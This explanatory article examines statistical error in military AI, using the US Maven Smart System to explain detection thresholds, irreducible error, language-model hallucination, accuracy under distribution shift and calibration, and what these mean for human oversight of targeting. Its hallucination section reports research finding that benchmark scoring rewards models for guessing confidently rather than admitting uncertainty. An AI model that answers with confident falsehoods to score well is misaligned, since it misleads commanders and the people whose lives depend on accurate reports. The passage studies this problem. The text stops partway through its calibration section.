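# Statistical error in military AI and the limits of human oversight in command and control

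## How people and learned systems share military command

Command and control is a commander's exercise of authority over military forces, together with the staff, communications and procedures that carry information to the commander and orders to the forces. Armed forces have used computers in command and control for decades, mostly for calculation and display. They now also use learned systems, which are software whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. These systems mark vehicles in drone video, rank possible targets, draft intelligence reports and propose plans, while people keep the formal authority to use force.

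A learned system infers from patterns, so some of its outputs are wrong even when every part works and every operator follows the manual. It is hard to predict which ones. Much of the debate about military AI is about whether the people who approve or supervise its use can catch those errors in time.

In hybrid command and control, learned systems do part of the sensing, analysis and planning, and people authorise action. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a University of Southern Denmark review by Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), describes much the same arrangement as "distributed agency" between humans and machines. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University asks commanders to consider the human and the machine as a single system with its own capabilities and limits. Such a system can perform poorly even with a good detector and a competent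 officer, if the officer trusts the detector in the wrong cases.

### Written rules and learned models

Older military software mostly runs on written rules. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A person chose the formula, another person can read it, and a wrong answer can be traced to a wrong input or a wrong line of code.

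Nobody can write out a comparable formula for recognising a tank in a satellite picture. Developers instead collect training data, such as many thousands of images in which people have marked the tanks, and run a procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the software's answers mostly agree with the marks. Those numbers, with the program that applies them, are the model. No person wrote down the grounds on which the model answers, so an officer who doubts an answer cannot look them up. This matters more for oversight than whether the software is consistent. Nadibaidze and colleagues distinguish rule-based software partly by its consistency, since it gives the same output every time for the same input, but a finished image detector can be just as repeatable.

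A detector of this sort typically gives each object it marks a confidence score between 0 and 1, meant to estimate how likely the output is to be right. Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software shows an object to an analyst. If three objects score 0.92, 0.61 and 0.34, the analyst sees all three with a threshold of 0.3, two with a threshold of 0.5, and one with a threshold of 0.7. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but also hides real targets, and no setting eliminates both errors unless the model separates targets from everything else perfectly. Whoever sets the threshold has therefore decided how much error to accept before any officer looks at the screen, and may not be the officer who uses the results. CSET recommends that commanders prepare their forces to adapt software settings as conditions and tolerance for risk change.

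Language models are also learned systems. They produce text by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece, and the resulting paragraph usually comes without a confidence score.

### From detection to strike

Targeting means applying capabilities, such as weapons, against people or objects to achieve specific objectives. Nadibaidze and colleagues list designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving targets among its stages. The cycle ends with the strike and an assessment of its result. Armed forces divide the stages differently, and work often returns to an earlier stage.

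The US Maven Smart System does most of this in one piece of software. Palantir supplies the system, which grew out of Project Maven, launched by the Pentagon in 2017 to detect, tag and track objects in surveillance footage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated it publicly in March 2026, and DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes much of what he said. With Maven as the example, people and software divide the work roughly as follows.

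1. Finding a possible target. Sensors produce more imagery than analysts can watch. A learned system scans it and marks whatever resembles the objects in its training data; people decide where to point the sensors and what to look for. Stanley explained that Maven began here because people at screens "get tired, they get distracted, they miss things".

2. Identifying it. The software proposes a class, for example a type of vehicle. An analyst compares the proposal with other sources and accepts or rejects it. In the demonstration a few mouse clicks turned an object on the screen into a formal detection, which then moved into a workflow.

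3. Analysing and vetting. People judge whether the object is a lawful target and worth a strike. Software has entered this step as well: Military Times reported in March 2026 that Maven used Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic, to rank targets by strategic importance and to draft legal justifications for strikes.

4. Tracking. Software can follow the object from one sensor feed to the next and keep its position current. Somebody still has to ask whether it is the same object, and whether civilians have moved in beside it.

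5. Choosing a means. The software recommends weapons and proposes courses of action, that is, alternative plans for dealing with the target. Officials select one. Part of this is old-fashioned calculation about range and blast, which written rules handle well.

6. Approving. A person with the authority to do so orders the strike or refuses it. That person may look at the raw imagery, but what arrives by default is the product of the five steps before.

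7. Striking and assessing. Learned systems can compare images from before and after and mark probable damage. People decide whether the strike hit what they meant to hit, and whom else it harmed.

A ranked list can make the human share of command look larger than it is. An officer who approves the fifth entry has decided only about that entry, not about the order of the list or the objects that fell below the threshold.

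Stanley also says more about the software than about the approval. In the passages DefenseScoop quotes, he says that "we" select an approach and move on to "actioning" the target, all from one system, but he does not name the rank or office that gives the order. Karen Gibson, a retired lieutenant general who directed intelligence at US Central Command, said in March that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", according to Military Times. Holding a commander responsible afterward is different from checking the decision beforehand. More than 120 members of the House of Representatives asked about that check after a missile struck a school in Minab, Iran.

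### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends a military decision which a person formally takes. By contrast, Nadibaidze and colleagues, following the International Committee of the Red Cross, define an autonomous weapon as a weapon system that, once active, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. They point out that diplomats at the United Nations have long concentrated on autonomous weapons, which belong to the last stage of targeting, and argue that this has drawn attention away from other uses of AI that might have more influence on how force is used. They are also wary of the word "support" because it presumes that the software strengthens human decisions, and they see many instances where the software appears to weaken them.

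Another set of terms describes where the person stands:

- Human in the loop: the system cannot act until a person approves the particular action. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that his firm works this way. Its drones have semi-autonomous targeting, but the impact always follows an operator's command.
- Human on the loop: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A Patriot air-defence battery in automatic mode, which fires at incoming missiles unless the crew intervenes, is a familiar case.
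- Human out of the loop: the system acts and nobody is in a position to intervene. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area after launch, searches for radar emissions and dives on the source.

Autonomy and learning are separate properties, though people often confuse them. A weapon like the Harpy can work by comparing signals with a stored list, so rule-based software makes the final choice. Maven relies heavily on learned components but, on Stanley's account, leaves the choice of action to people. An argument about autonomy therefore needs further support before it can be applied to learning, and vice versa.

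### How widely the United States uses Maven

Maven takes in satellite imagery, drone video, radar data, intercepted signals, intelligence reports and maps. Officials say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). It produces a shared map with detections and tracks, target classes, weapon recommendations and complete strike packages in minutes or less, work that used to take hours. However, in Pentagon data from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reports that Maven has replaced six to ten separate IT systems and is spreading into logistics, force readiness and budgeting, which means much of its use is unrelated to strikes.

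The US military uses the Maven Smart System in every combatant command (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). About 50,000 people had access in January 2026, and more than 100,000 had it by September, according to a defence official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). A licence that took effect on 1 October opened the system to the whole Marine Corps, including reserves. About 5,500 Marines had used it in the month before an August training meeting.

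Most of that growth came during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Officials credit Maven with helping to strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. They offer these numbers as proof of success, but the numbers don't show how many of the targets were the right ones.

In a television interview on 11 October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claimed that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Clubic, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). With 40-hour weeks, that is a fall from about four hours of human work per strike to about 14 seconds. The claim comes from the vendor and concerns planning, not approval. If it is roughly right, strikes have lost most of the human attention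 they used to get before reaching the approving officer.

### The 2026 strategy and the models inside Maven

Maven's growth fits the AI strategy that Secretary Pete Hegseth set out in a memorandum on 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now also calls itself, orders seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, GenAI.mil, gives some three million military and civilian staff access to commercial language models.

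Several of its instructions bear on error. Hegseth tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". New models should reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. Test and evaluation policies that inhibit rapid fielding are listed as "blockers", alongside contracting and hiring, and a board that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute. The unclassified text contains no instruction about which decisions a person must take, so that has to come from the law of war and other military rules.

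The memorandum also requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use". The department and Anthropic soon disagreed over this requirement because the company wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on 25 September, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports.

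The exact date Claude left Maven is uncertain. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, cites sources who described Claude as part of Maven and said the department was still using it until about the end of September, including in operations against Iran. Both accounts could be true if the later use was outside Maven, but they are not easy to reconcile. On 5 October the Pentagon said it had stopped using all Anthropic products, and Sankar confirmed the replacement a few days later.

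Palantir makes no AI models of its own, Sankar told CBS in an interview (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026), so Claude's replacements in Maven came from other companies. Michael mentioned Maven users working with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, which have different strengths "depending on the mission". For the department as a whole, Sankar listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download and run) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Because Maven's learned components change, an officer's experience with one may be a poor guide to its replacement a few months later.

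In a letter of 9 March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it stable funding and a formal place in the defence budget. *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, a Reuters report on the decision carried by The Business Standard, described Maven as a command-and-control platform that analyses battlefield data and identifies targets. Feinberg set a deadline of the end of September. Harper, writing on 22 September, still described the transition as ordered rather than complete.

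Feinberg wrote that the new status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and create clear lines of accountability. That is hard to reconcile with the list of blockers in the January strategy. His letter also moves the administration and oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to a programme office under the chief digital and AI officer. The January strategy requires that officer's organisation to track how fast it deploys new systems and report the results monthly.

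## Why a learned system errs even when it works as designed

Maven misidentified roughly 40 per cent of objects in the Pentagon's 2024 data. Ordinary faults, such as a bad sensor feed or mislabelled training images, may explain part of that. But a learned system with no faults still makes mistakes, because the evidence is often ambiguous, the training data are finite, and the chosen model may not suit the task. These causes need different remedies, and changing the software cannot make ambiguous evidence clear.

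### How a classifier turns examples into probabilities

A classifier is a learned system that sorts inputs into categories. Developers write the input as x, for instance all the pixel values of an image, and the category as y, for instance "military" or "civilian". They choose a flexible function, usually a neural network, and training adjusts its numbers to reduce a penalty. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the function gave to the right answer. The penalty is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and rises to about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

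This penalty pulls the scores toward real frequencies. Suppose 100 training images look identical to the software, but 70 show military vehicles and 30 show civilian ones. The software must give all 100 the same score. A score of 0.99 for "military" brings a small penalty on the 70 but such a large one on the 30 that the average is 1.39. A score of 0.7 gives the lowest possible average, 0.61. The trained function therefore approximates p(y|x), the probability of category y given the input x. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, describe classifiers in the same way to non-technical readers, with the armed forces mainly in mind.

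### The error that stays in the evidence

Now suppose training went perfectly and the software has the exact value of p(y|x) for every input. The best it can do is name the most probable category. For the 100 identical images that category is "military", which is wrong 30 times. For any input, the chance of being wrong is 1 minus the largest of the category probabilities, and the average over all inputs is the irreducible error:

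E[1 − max p(y|x)]

Here E means the average over the inputs the system receives, and max selects the most probable category for each. Statisticians also call this quantity the Bayes error. No classifier that uses only x can have a lower average error, whether learned from data or written by hand.

An example with one hypothetical sensor shows how large this error can be. The sensor reduces each vehicle to a single number, such as the strength of its heat signature on a standard scale. Readings for civilian vehicles follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Readings for military vehicles follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 2. Half the vehicles are civilian and half are military, and the software reports "military" whenever the reading exceeds a threshold.

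| Threshold | Civilian vehicles reported as military (false positives) | Military vehicles missed | All vehicles misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 26.1% |

The threshold of 1, halfway between the two means, gives the fewest mistakes overall, and its error rate of 15.9 per cent is the irreducible error for this sensor. A commander most worried about hitting civilians may prefer a threshold of 2, which cuts false positives to about one in 44 civilian vehicles but misses half of the military vehicles. The analyst would then see only vehicles with a confidence score above 0.88. The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, which no one can determine from the data.

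Reducing these errors requires new information, not more training on the same sensor. A vehicle with a reading of 1.5 has a 73 per cent chance of being military, however many examples the system learns from. If a second sensor is equally good and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, averaging the two readings lowers both error rates to 7.9 per cent. Averaging four such sensors lowers both to 2.3 per cent. But independent errors are hard to get. Measuring the same hot lorry twice with the same instrument adds little if the lorry really is as hot as a military vehicle, and dust can blind several sensors at once.

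"Irreducible" therefore always means irreducible with these inputs. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to decision-support systems. It points out that enough flips of a fair coin will show that heads comes up half the time, but won't help anyone predict the next flip. It treats a commander's question about where the enemy will move as the same kind of problem, and criticises a Russian statement that AI could eliminate uncertainty in assessing a situation. The military question is harder than the coin flip because an opposing commander may not have decided yet, in which case no sensor can detect the decision. He also has a strong incentive to make his vehicles look civilian, which pushes the two curves closer together.

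### Too little data, or the wrong kind of model

Real classifiers only approximate p(y|x), partly because their training data are finite, and this adds to the irreducible error. If the true share of military vehicles among identical-looking images is 70 per cent, a sample of ten will give a share between 55 and 85 per cent about two times in three. With a thousand images, the range narrows to roughly 69 to 71 per cent. But even a large training set can contain very few images of a particular vehicle under snow.

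Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate the problem by fitting a curve to 11 points taken from a simple parabola with small measurement errors. The fitted curve follows the parabola well where the points lie close together, but drifts away from it across a wide gap between two points. A more flexible function, such as a deep neural network, could swing wildly up and down in that gap. The fitted function still returns a number for every input there, without any warning that no training example was nearby.

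An ill-fitting model also causes errors, and more data don't fix them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the 1980s and 1990s, when many language models predicted each word from only the two words before it. Such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, because both end in "out of". If the two sentences are equally common, it gets "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time, however much text its developers collect. A model that uses the whole sentence doesn't have this limitation.

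Nobody knows the true p(y|x) for vehicles in a war, so nobody can divide a measured error rate exactly among the three causes, but the 2024 figures allow a rough inference. Human analysts identified 84 per cent of objects correctly. If they had only the imagery that Maven had, the irreducible error was at most 16 per cent, and at least 24 of Maven's 40 percentage points of error came from causes that better data or a better model could have reduced.

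### Why a language model writes plausible falsehoods

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Many services then sample the next piece, meaning they draw it at random, with more probable pieces drawn more often.

Birthdays show how a model can be likely to give a false answer. Training text contains many sentences in which a date follows "was born on", so the model learns to put a date there. But no pattern connects a person's name to a particular date. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can do no better than spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. The 364 wrong dates then account for 99.7 per cent of the probability given to dates, so unless the model is likely to decline to answer, a confident false date is by far the most probable outcome.

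In May 2025, a team of four researchers, three of whom work at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, for the birthday of one team member, Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Sometimes a model's most likely answer is a particular falsehood. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a model that received a riddle about a surgeon who cannot operate on a boy because the boy is his son. The riddle states that the surgeon is the boy's father, but the model answered that the surgeon is the boy's mother. A similar riddle, common on the web, has the answer "his mother" and tests whether people assume that surgeons are men. The altered riddle was similar enough to the familiar one that the model gave the familiar answer.

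The same kind of error can affect a military operation. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on four anonymous sources, that US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel because intelligence indicated it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. An analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel*. The cause of the chatbot's error is not public.

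### A lower limit on falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first proved that a language model can be forced into some falsehoods by the statistics of its training, even under ideal conditions. The 2025 paper generalises the result by turning writing into a yes-or-no test. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half drawn evenly from all plausible falsehoods. Count a statement as accepted if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Then check how often this procedure accepts a falsehood or rejects a truth. The model's rate of false output obeys

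error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the share of training text and the share of the model's own output that pass the 1/|E| cut-off.

The formula holds because both kinds of misclassification lead the model to produce falsehoods. If the procedure accepts falsehoods, the model gives them a noticeable probability and will sometimes write them. If it rejects truths, the model gives them too little probability. In a well-calibrated model, the missing probability has to go to other statements below the cut-off, nearly all of which are false because falsehoods are so much more numerous. The factor of 2 arises because truths and falsehoods each form half of the pile. A model that misclassifies 10 per cent of the pile must therefore produce falsehoods about 20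 per cent of the time, less the two corrections, even if the training text contains no errors.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a model's minimum error rate depends on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Their full theorem subtracts a correction that shrinks as the training set grows. With a million training examples the correction is about 12 percentage points, so the guaranteed minimum error is only about 8 per cent. With 100 million examples the minimum rises to about 18 per cent.

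The result has other limits. *Innovation* (2026) shows that one version of the 2023 bound no longer rules anything out once the training text is large enough relative to the number of possible unseen statements, unless one makes a further assumption about how probable the facts are. The 2025 theorem applies most naturally to base models, which have learned from a large body of text but have not yet had the later training that makes them useful assistants. Kalai and colleagues say that other systems need not produce falsehoods. A program with a database of questions and a calculator could answer what it covers and reply "I don't know" to the rest. It would make no false statements, though it would be badly calibrated in the sense of the theorem. A lower bound also does not measure the error rate of the models that armed forces use today.

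Kalai and colleagues argue that falsehoods persist after the later training because of the tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by declining, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined graded this way. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer lost nine points, answering would improve a model's expected score only if it was more than 90 per cent confident.

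The paper shows that developers have an incentive to build models that guess, but it doesn't measure how much of the problem the incentive explains. The incentive still matters to armed forces because, under the January strategy, new commercial models should reach US forces within 30 days of public release. A model that developers tuned for public tests may still guess in military use.

### Probabilistic does not mean random

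A trained classifier usually returns the same probability, say 0.73, every time it runs on the same image with the same software. The probability describes the mixture of cases that look like that image. Stadelmann and colleagues call machine learning "stochastic", a word that can wrongly suggest that the classifier's output varies at random.

If a classifier mistakes a farm vehicle in an image for a rocket launcher, it will do so every time it receives that image, and so will every other copy of the software. Running it again therefore doesn't provide an independent check. More than 100,000 people use Maven, so a weakness in a shared model could cause the same error in many headquarters at once. Human analysts can also share mistakes, through common training or a bad briefing, but they are not exact copies of one another.

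Language models often give different answers to the same question, as with the three birthdays. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" across ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. An operator can switch off random sampling so that the model always picks the most probable next piece of text, but the answers may still vary if the model runs on a provider's servers. Tiny rounding differences between runs can change which of two almost equally probable pieces the model picks, and that choice affects everything that follows. The provider may also have replaced the model since the last run.

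An analyst can make some use of this variation, because three different birthdays are good evidence that the model is guessing. Three identical answers are much weaker evidence that it is right, since the model could give the same wrong answer to the surgeon riddle, "his mother", every time.

### Is error inherent?

Stadelmann and colleagues write that "being error-free is not part of the methodology" because a learned system picks up statistical patterns from finite and imperfect data. Its output is plausible given those data but can be false in any particular case. Its mistakes also differ from human ones because it reaches its answers differently. Methods for estimating uncertainty exist, but they require computing power and expertise, commercial systems often lack them, and none removes the underlying problem. Stadelmann and colleagues conclude that a person who can check the result independently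 has to do so.

In one hypothetical case, a system that ranks possible targets gives a high score to a site whose features match those of hostile sites from earlier conflicts. Since the developers collected their data, the same pattern has come to indicate a civilian logistics operation. The software correctly detects the match, as it was designed to, but the conclusion is wrong. An operator who knows the area might catch the error.

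This is persuasive as a warning, but "inherent" is too strong. If the sensor's military mean were 10 instead of 2, with the threshold at 5, the error would fall below one in a million. A statistical method can make very few mistakes when the evidence separates the categories well enough. With the mean at 2, a handwritten rule that reports "military" above a reading of 1 has the same 15.9 per cent error as the best learned model, because the error comes from overlap in the evidence.

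People and older machines err too. Radar engineers have always had to set a threshold that either lets in some noise or misses some faint echoes. The analysts in the 2024 comparison got 16 per cent of objects wrong. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* reports that Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, argued in 2021 that AI might do better than people, citing an analysis that attributed about half of the US-caused civilian casualties it examined in Afghanistan to misidentification. That figure is a share of casualties rather than an error rate, so it can't show that AI would do better, but it does show that human identification is a poor standard of safety. Stadelmann and colleagues themselves accept that AI may beat the human average on a given task.

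There is some hope for oversight because people and software make different mistakes. A reviewer can therefore catch many of the software's errors, provided he or she looks at the evidence and not only at the software's answer.

Error rates also fall as models improve. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, reliably counted the letters in "DEEPSEEK" where V3 had failed. Kalai and colleagues infer that V3 was a poor model for the task. Examples of silly mistakes therefore go out of date quickly, and perhaps few current models still fail the surgeon riddle. But better models don't remove the errors caused by overlapping evidence, and a low error rate can still produce many errors when the pace is high. An error rate of only 1 per cent across the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran in 38 days would mean 130 wrong targets.

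A system can also be designed to withhold an answer when a reading is ambiguous. Suppose the software in the sensor example, with the means back at 0 and 2, gives no answer for readings between 0 and 2 and classifies the rest. It then classifies 52 per cent of vehicles and gets about 4.4 per cent of those wrong, compared with 15.9 per cent when it had to classify every vehicle. Somebody still has to deal with the other 48 per cent, which are the hardest cases. Withholding an answer helps a lot if an analyst has another source or time to wait, but it only passes the uncertainty on to a commander who has to decide within a minute from the same sensor.

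When the evidence for two categories overlaps and the system has to answer, some answers will be wrong however good the model is, and no one can tell which from the evidence alone. Learning from data adds other mistakes, which become rarer with more data and better models but are hard to locate in advance because no person drew the boundary between the categories. This doesn't mean that learned systems err often, or that a person working alone would err less.

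### How the failures differ from those of ordinary software

Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, raised this difference with members of Congress on 16 September 2026. Chapa, a research fellow at the University of Massachusetts Boston, was a witness at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). According to Military Times, he argued that besides asking how autonomous a system is, policymakers should ask whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards.

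Chapa said that statistical systems can fail differently from traditional software, for example by producing substantially different outputs after relatively small changes in the input. Thresholds cause part of this. In the sensor example, readings of 0.99 and 1.01 give nearly the same probability of a military vehicle, 49.5 and 50.5 per cent, but an officer who sees only the label gets "civilian" for one and "military" for the other. Showing the officer the probability would fix that. It doesn't help when the probability itself jumps between two similar images, which can happen when a flexible model had few similar training examples.

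Ordinary software can be sensitive to small changes as well. A single wrong character can crash a program, and any rule with a cut-off gives different results on either side of it. But an engineer can read the rule and find the cut-off before anyone uses the program. With a learned model, engineers mostly have to try inputs to look for places where a small change alters the result. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), similarly says that these systems are "trained, not programmed" and that nobody can reliably predict their behaviour under conditions unlike their training. The paper also accepts that there is a serious military case for AI-based autonomy.

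Chapa was also concerned that, with more complex systems, it can be difficult to work out afterwards how a particular recommendation came about. If the unit has kept the image and the exact version of the software, investigators can rerun a fixed classifier and get the same score, but this only reproduces the mistake and doesn't explain it. A language model that samples its text may produce different text when rerun, so the unit needs to have saved the original output and the prompt that led to it.

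He called for more education about AI across the armed forces, with special training for people who work with targeting and intelligence systems. Stadelmann and colleagues want much the same, arguing that an operator who understands how a model reaches its answers will be less surprised by a confident wrong one. Such an operator would at least know to check a high score against another source rather than run the same image again.

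## Why tests do not show where a system will fail in the field

Armed forces can test a learned system before they use it, and a good test shows fairly well how often the system errs on data like the test data. It shows much less about which answers will be wrong, or how often the system will err on different data.

### What a test score measures

To test an image detector, evaluators collect images that the developers did not use in training, mark the right answers, and count how often the detector agrees. If it gets 600 of 1,000 images right, its accuracy on images of that kind is about 60 per cent, give or take 3 points. That is a good estimate of the average, but it doesn't separate easy images from hard ones.

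Suppose 95 per cent of the test images show desert and 5 per cent show snow. The software classifies 98 per cent of the desert images correctly and 30 per cent of the snow images. Its overall score is 94.6 per cent, but a unit that uses it in a snowy country will get correct results only 30 per cent of the time. Evaluators can reveal this weakness by reporting the score for each condition separately, provided they thought of the condition and have enough images of it.

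A test also measures only what its evaluators chose to measure. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in the strike on it. Two men were killed and a third was maimed. The survivor told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home, which the US military rejected. Even if his account is true, an object-recognition test would count Maven's detection as a success, because there was a vehicle on the road.

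### Maven's published accuracy

The figures of 60 per cent for Maven and 84 per cent for human analysts come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, the same data put Maven below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. The Maven figures are for the models that recognise objects. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, distinguishes those models from the Maven Smart System, which displays their detections.

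Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book about Project Maven, told The Wire China that Maven's models could not recognise objects in the snow when the US military used them to help Ukraine in 2022. They also could not tell intact tanks from tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. Models that worked well enough in the desert had also dropped to 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. Manson gives no score for human analysts in snow, so these figures do not show how far Maven trailed them there.

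Human accuracy is also hard to measure. Manson says Maven's developers struggled to say whether their software was better or worse than people because they had no human baseline. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, warns that "human accuracy" depends heavily on who takes the test and how. For a well-known set of photographs, researchers long quoted a human error rate of 5.1 per cent. A more careful study later found that only models from 2020 matched the strongest human labeller.

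"Accuracy" can mean different things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* puts Maven's accuracy at about 80 per cent a week into its first field trials, which began in December 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong. Both figures could be true. If a video shows 100 vehicles and the software marks 80 of them plus 100 rocks and shadows, it has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but 56 per cent of its marks are wrong.

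No later official accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, claims "high accuracy" in its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Officials mostly quote results about speed. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, told a conference in May 2025 that one targeting cell had cut its timeline from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). CSIS writes that Maven's performance has "improved dramatically" since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but the result it cites from those exercises is that about 20 people matched the output of a cell that once had more than 2,000.

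The 60 per cent figure is probably out of date, since developers have had two years to improve the models. Manson reported in 2026 that the military has collected an enormous amount of imagery of Chinese ships since 2023 and can sometimes recognise a destroyer, but that accuracy still falls short of what anyone would want. Shabibi wrote in November 2026 that there is no evidence that Maven has made targeting more accurate. Without newer figures, outsiders can't tell whether accuracy has improved.

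### How war changes the data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a system and the data it receives in use. The inputs can change, as when snow covers tanks, or the right answer can change while the inputs look the same, as when a military building becomes a school.

Weather can reduce one model's accuracy much more than another's. *A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022) tested person detection from a drone on images with added falling snow. The snow reduced a simple neural network's accuracy from 73 to 58 per cent, but a deeper network's only from 94 to 90 per cent. Sensors also matter. Manson describes drone boats with a single camera, where one drop of spray can interrupt the tracking of another vessel, and notes that several lenses would make the boat less vulnerable.

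Equipment changes during a war. The turretless tanks in Ukraine mattered because the models could not be used to assess battle damage if they gave destroyed and working tanks the same label. US personnel gathered satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and the companies that supplied the models retrained them, which helped. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that some of this happened overnight. But she told The Wire China that the recovery still took time, which an army may not have in the opening days of a war.

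A site's use can also change after it is recorded. The school in Minab that a US missile struck on 28 February had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, a wall separated the two from some time between 2013 and 2016. Sources told CNN that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence. Former officials blamed people and stale data rather than AI, so Minab is not a known case of model error. But it shows how an accurate entry can become wrong over ten years. If a test had used the old entry as the correct answer, labelling the school a military site would have counted as correct.

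An enemy also chooses many of the inputs and looks for a detector's weaknesses. Ihor Matviyuk of Aero Center told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets in Ukraine because "they are all still camouflaged". Suppose a certain pattern of netting defeats a detector and appears in one of every 10,000 test images. The test result holds only while the pattern is rare. An enemy who discovers it can put it on every vehicle, and the detector may then miss nearly all of them.

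### High confidence on unfamiliar data

An operator would at least have a warning if a system's confidence scores fell whenever the data were unfamiliar. Whether they fall depends on calibration, which is how closely the scores match the proportion of outputs that are correct. In a well-calibrated system, about 60 per cent of outputs with a score of 0.6 are correct.

Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They group the outputs by score, take the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a detector scores 800 objects at 0.9 and gets 720 of them right, which is perfect calibration. It scores another 200 at 0.6 and gets only 80 right, a gap of 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error is only 4 points, even though the scores in the second group are badly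 wrong.

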